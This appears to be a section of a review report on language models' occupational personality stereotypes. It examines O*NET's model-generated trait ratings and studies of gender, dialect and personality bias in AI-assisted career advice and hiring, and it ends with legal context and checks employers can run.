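Task descriptions give a model evidence about a job beyond its reputation. If the prompt lists sterilising combs and cutting hair to clients' instructions, the model can infer that barbers need steady hands and some patience with people. This should help most with obscure or new jobs, which appear rarely in the training data.

But every prompt that Putka and colleagues tested also included the occupation's title, so researchers cannot tell from the ratings whether a model used the tasks or simply recognised the word "barber". They could test this by replacing the title with a code number, or by attaching the title "surgeon" to a barber's tasks. If the ratings hardly changed, the model would be basing them mainly on the tasks.

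Expert calibration corrects the models' tendency to rate traits too highly, but it also builds the experts' beliefs into the ratings. All 21 traits have higher average ratings in jobs that need extensive preparation than in jobs that need almost none, and the overall average rises from 0.53 to 1.76. The average for intellectual curiosity rises from −0.14 to 2.39, and the level of preparation accounts for 83% of the variance in that trait. Chemists presumably need more curiosity than dishwashers, but it is less obvious that they need more humility and sincerity. Raters may be giving prestigious jobs credit for good qualities in general. Because the models and the experts mostly agree on this pattern, comparing them can't show whether it is correct.

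Averaging ratings from several models reduces only the errors that differ between them. In an invented example, the correct ratings for a trait have a variance of 1 across occupations, all models share an error with a variance of 0.5, and each model also has an independent error with a variance of 0.3. Averaging three models reduces the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the shared part at 0.5. The apparent reliability is then (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.94, because the reliability formula includes the shared error in its estimate of the true variance. The correlation with the correct ratings is only √(1 / 1.6), or 0.79, and would reach only 0.82 with infinitely many models.

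O\*NET's reliability of 0.98 is less convincing because two of its three models are versions of the same product, and all three probably learned from much of the same text. That text may well include O\*NET's earlier ratings, which have been public for years. Future models can also learn from the new ratings, so their agreement with O\*NET will be weaker evidence that the ratings are right.

O\*NET's updating plan reuses the 125 expert profiles to calibrate future models, with an expert reviewing the results. Collecting new expert ratings for different occupations every few years would cost more but would reveal errors that the current set can't.

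### Chatbots that recommend careers

A chatbot that recommends careers works in the opposite direction, from a person to an occupation. Its suggestions could depend on the user's personality ("I'm quiet and careful") or background ("I'm a woman from a small town"). Only a test that varies the personality can show which traits the model treats as suited to each job. Varying gender or nationality measures a different bias, even if the recommendations are just as stereotyped.

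Some experiments in earlier sections are relevant here, though none involved a user asking for career advice. Peng and colleagues come closest to testing occupational personality, because Claude Opus 4.6 chose jobs to fit their fictional characters' traits, but it was told to do so and there were only ten characters. Cao and colleagues studied invented people who had a gender and a background but no personality.

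Data on real workers suggest that personality should affect career recommendations only modestly. Software developers in the Estonian survey averaged 44.9 for extraversion, compared with 50 for all workers. If 2% of workers are developers, and extraversion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 both among developers and among all workers, then about 2.9% of people who score 40 are developers, compared with 1.1% of people who score 60. The lower-scoring group is nearly three times as likely to work in software, but over 97% of both groups do something else. A chatbot that suggests programming to every shy user and sales to every outgoing one would therefore give personality too much weight.

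These percentages also don't show who would be good at the job or enjoy it. A chatbot could probably give better career advice if it knew the user's interests, skills and qualifications, and the jobs available nearby, than if it knew their personality score.

A direct test would give a chatbot the same request many times, changing one detail at a time. Researchers could describe the user as "quiet", as "outgoing", or without mentioning personality, and repeat all three versions for men and women. Different suggestions for quiet and outgoing users would show an occupational personality stereotype. If the chatbot suggested programming to a quiet man and library work to a quiet woman, its advice would depend on gender even when it appeared to be about personality.

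## Hiring: where occupational profiles could affect decisions

The way a language model characterises an occupation could affect job applicants even if nobody asks the model what people in that occupation are like. An employer might use the model to write job advertisements, draft interview questions, infer applicants' personalities or score how well they "fit" the job. Most of the evidence on these uses concerns gender or accuracy, not occupational personality profiles.

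| Use of the model | Evidence that an occupational personality profile affects it |
|---|---|
| Writing the advertisement | Indirect: trait words in advertisements are linked to models' recommendations, but researchers have not tested which words models choose |
| Drafting interview questions | None |
| Inferring personality from a CV or interview | Direct evidence on accuracy, none on whether the job title changes the result |
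| Scoring fit | Direct evidence that the job affects which gender a model recommends, none for personality |

### Advertisements and interview questions

A model writing a job advertisement for a sales manager might include the word "competitive" because people often describe sales managers that way. No study appears to have tested this by having models write advertisements for many occupations and comparing the traits listed, though researchers have tested how models respond to such words in an advertisement.

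In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles differed only in gender. The jobs came from 40 invented advertisements, half of which used assertive words such as "competitive" and half cooperative words such as "supportive".

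| Candidate | Assertive advertisements | Cooperative advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference between the two kinds of advertisement was statistically significant for women but not for men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women in assertive advertisements, but women scored only 0.13 points below men on those and 0.42 points above men on the cooperative ones.

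The advertisements were also for different jobs, with assertive ones having titles like "Regional Director" and cooperative ones having titles like "Patient Care Coordinator". Most of the effect remained when the models were given only the descriptions, and there was no significant effect when they were given only the titles. But a description of patient care reveals the job even without its title, so the models may have been responding to the occupation as well as the wording.

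A second experiment kept the job title the same and changed the job description. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented groups, and the other listed requirements such as "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates' average score was 8.45 with the first version and 6.25 with the second, while white candidates' average was 7.16 and 6.16. Scores fell more for Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates than for white candidates, but all three groups still scored slightly higher than white candidates with the second version.

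A language model might write interview questions about deadlines for accountants and about small talk for barbers, which would be partly sensible because the jobs differ. Nobody seems to have measured whether models also write questions about stereotyped traits that the job doesn't require.

### Who gets the callback

The largest study of models' hiring recommendations is *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025). It used 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal. For each one, six open models chose whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" based on the job title and description. The models were told that the two candidates were equally qualified and were given no CVs.

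The models differed widely in how often they chose the woman, and reversing the order of "Mr." and "Ms." changed several models' answers.

| Model | Women chosen | Women chosen, order reversed | Segregation | Advertised pay in women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1% | 100% | 33% | 57% lower |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 20% | 21% | 13% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 41% | 25% | 9% lower |
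| Granite 3.1 8B | 61% | 80% | 21% | 9% lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 99% | 32% | 16% higher |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 99% | 38% | 48% lower |

For the last two columns, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold for choosing the woman until women received half the callbacks. Segregation is the share of women's callbacks that would have to move to other occupations to match the distribution of men's callbacks. For example, if 60% of women's callbacks and 40% of men's were for teaching jobs, and the rest were for building jobs, segregation would be 20%. The pay figures are approximate percentages, converted from the study's logarithmic figures.

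Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most models favour men, but three of the six chose women more often. Ministral's preference depends almost entirely on the order of the candidates, so it is weak evidence about gender. The occupational patterns are more informative because they come from comparing jobs within the same model.

Llama 3.1 had the most stable overall rate, so the researchers examined it in more detail. It chose women for 31% of construction jobs, 31% of installation and repair jobs and 36% of production jobs. The highest shares were 50% for personal care and service, the group that includes barbers, and 48% for arts, entertainment and media.

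These rates correlated with real employers' preferences. About 2% of the advertisements explicitly requested a man or a woman, and Llama 3.1 called back women more often in occupations where more advertisements requested them. The correlation was 0.84 across broad occupational groups and 0.48 across detailed occupations. The pattern remained after excluding the advertisements that stated a preference. When an advertisement stated one, Llama 3.1 usually followed it, choosing a man for 87% of those that requested men and a woman for 90% of those that requested women.

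### Trait words in the advertisements

The words in an advertisement predicted about half the variation in Llama 3.1's probability of choosing the woman. Mentions of career counselling raised that probability by 7.6 percentage points and mentions of writing by 5.6, while several technical and financial skills lowered it by 1.6 to 4.5 points.

Some of the words described personality. Empathy, sincerity, honesty, curiosity and imagination were linked to women, and aggression and vigilance to men. If a model adds "empathy" to an advertisement because it associates the job with caring people, another model screening applicants might favour women.

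These are correlations, however, because the researchers did not add or remove the word "empathy" while keeping everything else the same, and the word appears in advertisements for particular kinds of work. The model's gendered words also matched employers' only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.10 for the words employers used when requesting women.

The study did not test whether Llama 3.1 would choose a quiet applicant over an outgoing one, since the applicants had no stated personality traits. It is direct evidence that the job affects which gender a model recommends, but only indirect evidence about personality.

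The direction of gender bias also varies between studies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a wider pattern of models scoring women higher, and suggests that the result may depend on the task and the language of the job description. A finding about one model and one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how another employer's system will behave.

### Giving the model a recruiter's personality

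Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also told Llama 3.1 to adopt a high or low level of each Big Five trait before choosing. Without an assigned personality, it chose women 41% of the time, and segregation was about 25% after the adjustment to equal callbacks.

| Recruiter's trait | Women chosen (high / low) | Segregation (high / low) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 95% / 26% | 32% / 30% |
| Conscientiousness | 23% / 48% | 35% / 5% |
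| Extraversion | 44% / 61% | 28% / about 25% |
| Agreeableness | 79% / 11% | about 25% / 14% |
| Emotional stability | 43% / 45% | about 25% / 6% |

Instructions about temperament therefore changed decisions about gender. An employer who tells a model to be a "meticulous, organised recruiter" could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

A disagreeable recruiter reduced segregation, but it is not a clear remedy. It chose women only 11% of the time, and the pay gap after the adjustment was larger than with no personality. It also refused to choose in 64% of cases, often on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory.

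The careless and anxious recruiters refused about a quarter of the time for less principled reasons. One answer from the careless recruiter was "Can't be bothered." Their low segregation may only mean that they chose more arbitrarily, which would not help an employer find the best applicant.

The researchers then had the model choose as each of 99 historical figures might. It chose women 99% of the time as the women's rights advocate Mary Wollstonecraft, and refused 99% of the time as Adolf Hitler. The model tended to choose more women when playing figures it rated as more open, which fits the results for the openness instruction.

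### From a person's dialect to an occupation

Two studies of dialect tested the reverse direction, in which models assign an occupation to a person. The earlier one, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), had models read texts in African American English or standard American English and match the writers to occupations. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and are now of historical interest.

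The occupations the models linked least to African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, all required a degree. Those they linked most to it included cook, soldier and guard. The prompts never mentioned race. When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, the models described them much more positively.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects. It paired 350 Wikipedia texts in dialect with standard German translations. For each pair, the models invented profiles of the two writers and then decided, for example, which writer should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers.

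Bias scores ran from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no bias. On decisions related to education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, which means it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Telling the models that a writer used dialect usually produced more bias than showing them the writer's text. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

Bui and colleagues also had the models assign personality adjectives to the two writers. The models strongly linked dialect with words such as "disorganized" and standard German with words such as "responsible". Standard German with random errors produced weaker bias than dialect on most traits, so bad spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

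These results are worrying for an employer who uses a model to judge written answers. However, the scores measure how consistently the models chose the stereotype, not how strongly they favoured it. A slight preference could decide every choice between two otherwise identical writers and still have little effect when one of them has a medical degree.

The studies also can't show what a model assumes about people who already hold a job. For example, a model that assigns people who write in dialect to farm work might not describe farmworkers as disorganised.

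### Inferring an applicant's personality

The most direct evidence on hiring comes from *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025). In Serbia and Montenegro, 159 job candidates and other professionals took a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and answered a chatbot's open questions, each about one facet of a trait.

The chatbot's scores agreed with the questionnaire for extraversion and conscientiousness, but not for the other three traits. The chatbot's scores were less affected by candidates' efforts to look good, which is an advantage in hiring, but they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. A sample of 159 could miss a modest effect, but an employer needs positive evidence that a score is useful.

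Models also inferred little about personality from ordinary interviews. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts from 518 adults who each spoke about their lives for about 15 minutes. No method it tested produced a correlation above 0.26 with the adults' own Big Five scores. Simply asking GPT-4.1 Mini gave correlations of 0.25 for conscientiousness and 0.13 for agreeableness. The adults' scores came from a ten-item questionnaire, which probably lowered the correlations somewhat. These were also not job interviews.

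Results from very small samples can differ sharply. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model classified people as high or low in extraversion. It was right for 30% to 40% of one group of 20 people and for 65% to 69% of another group of 26.

None of these studies changed the job title to see whether the model's impression of the person changed with it. A model could rate an applicant as reserved because of her answers or because she is applying to be an accountant, and these correlations don't show which.

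### When applicants use models too

Job applicants can ask a model to answer a personality test in whatever way would suit the job. The model then has to infer how the ideal worker would answer, and those answers are in practice a personality profile of the occupation.

In an early experiment, *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023), GPT-4 was better at faking than 99.6% of students on a personality test that was easy to fake and 91.8% on a harder one. In a later comparison with 100 working adults, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT did not consistently outperform people. One way to check for faking is to ask about things that don't exist, and ChatGPT became less likely to claim familiarity with them once the researchers told it about the checks. Both studies tested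 older models than applicants can use now.

Real applicants seem to have been slower to use generative AI in hiring assessments. *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,675 applicants in 2024. Fewer than 3% reported using generative AI alone, though up to 19% reported combining it with tools such as search engines. Use rose in 2025, and a warning about the consequences reduced it. Applicants may have been reluctant to admit using it.

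Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, found almost no change in applicants' average test scores after ChatGPT's release. That is reassuring about the typical applicant, but an average can hide inflated scores among the top scorers. Suppose 3% of applicants use a model to raise their scores by one standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, but if the employer interviews everyone above a cutoff that 5% of honest applicants reach, about 14% of those interviewed will have used the model.

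Employers can make faking harder by supervising the test or by using forced-choice questions, in which applicants choose between equally attractive statements. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment* recommends caution with apparent signs of AI use, such as switching browser tabs, because they don't prove cheating. Hogrefe sells personality tests, but this advice seems sound.

Job applicants also present themselves differently when they know an algorithm will judge them. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports, from research with over 13,000 participants, that applicants emphasised their analytical strengths and played down empathy and creativity. A model might therefore underrate the empathy of people applying for caring jobs.

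### The law

Discrimination law does not generally protect introversion. A personality score becomes a legal problem mainly when it disadvantages people because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. For example, a model that gives anxious applicants lower scores could disadvantage people with anxiety disorders.

The EU's AI Act lists recruitment and selection as a high-risk use of AI. Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain that this brings duties on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the current text.

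In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers hiring practices that look neutral but disproportionately exclude a protected group. An employer using such a practice must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a personality screen, the women's rate is only 70% of the men's. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases less priority, but it did not change the statute.

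Some states and cities have their own rules. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 2023, requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have a recent independent bias audit and to notify applicants. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass it while stereotyping accountants as introverts. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and requires them to disclose its use.

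### The case for using traits, and the case against

Personality can help an employer predict performance. Dukanovic and Krpan cite a meta-analysis in which sales performance correlated with conscientiousness at 0.31 and with extraversion at 0.22, after statistical corrections. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.31 means that the more conscientious of two random salespeople would be the better performer about 60% of the time. That is useful to an employer hiring many people, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

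Employers that don't use a structured assessment often rely on an unstructured one. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe research by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that interviewers at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their hobbies and style. There is less room for this favouritism when every applicant answers the same questions about a trait the job demonstrably needs and the scoring is fixed in advance.

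The first argument against using personality tests in hiring is that the evidence for them has long been weak. According to *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, a 1965 review found little evidence that the tests predicted job performance. Several later reviews agreed, but employers kept using them. Psychologists became more accepting of the tests because of the Big Five, but the dispute continued.

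Using a model to infer the trait weakens the prediction further. Dukanovic and Krpan report that scores inferred this way typically correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose a model's score correlates at 0.4 with a questionnaire score that correlates at 0.31 with sales. If the model's score is otherwise unrelated to sales, its correlation with sales is only 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.12. Of two applicants, the one with the higher score would then sell more about 54% of the time.

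A validated personality questionnaire can be worth using as one part of a hiring decision. There is much less reason to let a language model guess both the applicant's personality and the personality the job needs. Even an accurate average personality profile for an occupation would be a bad basis for rejecting anyone, since people in the same job differ almost as much as people in general.

### Checks an employer can run

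An employer can test a model for occupational stereotypes by changing the job title while keeping the CV the same. For example, the model can rate how outgoing an applicant is, once for an accounting vacancy and once for an event-planning vacancy. The two ratings should match because the applicant is the same. A fit score can reasonably differ if the jobs need different skills, so a test of fit should change only the title and keep the duties and requirements the same. Titles alone had little effect in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment, so the employer should also try changing the trait words in the advertisement.

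Testing a model with a single CV is not enough to establish a general bias. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found no overall link between scores and the caste associations of Indian surnames. Yet in one case, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same CV 55 with one surname and 78 with another. An employer who tested only that pair could mistake an isolated result for a general bias. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a more thorough method, which creates profiles with every combination of several features and estimates how much each feature changes the score.

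Written summaries need a separate check because two applicants with the same score could still leave a manager with different impressions if the model writes favourably about one's kindness and the other's results. The employer can give the model applications from equally qualified people with different genders or previous occupations, then count how often it uses "warm", "analytical" or "driven" for each group.

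An employer who looks only at a model's shortlist can miss changes in how it scores applicants. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the applicant every time.

Scores need calibrating for each model, though, because the cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. Asking the model to compare applicants directly is riskier, because all four models picked the stronger CV more often when it was shown second. An employer that uses comparisons should run them in both orders.

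Finally, the employer should require evidence that the trait predicts performance in that job. Employers can use O\*NET's ratings to choose which traits to test, but the ratings are judgments about what helps, not measurements of performance. To test a trait directly, an employer could score applicants on it, make hiring decisions without using the scores, and later compare the scores with the performance of those hired.

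Many employers have too few people to test whether a trait predicts performance in a job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the trait and performance at the usual significance level, an employer needs performance data on about 85 people. For a correlation of 0.12, it needs over 500. A small firm could instead rely on published evidence for the same test in a similar job, and leave the trait out of its hiring decisions if there is none.
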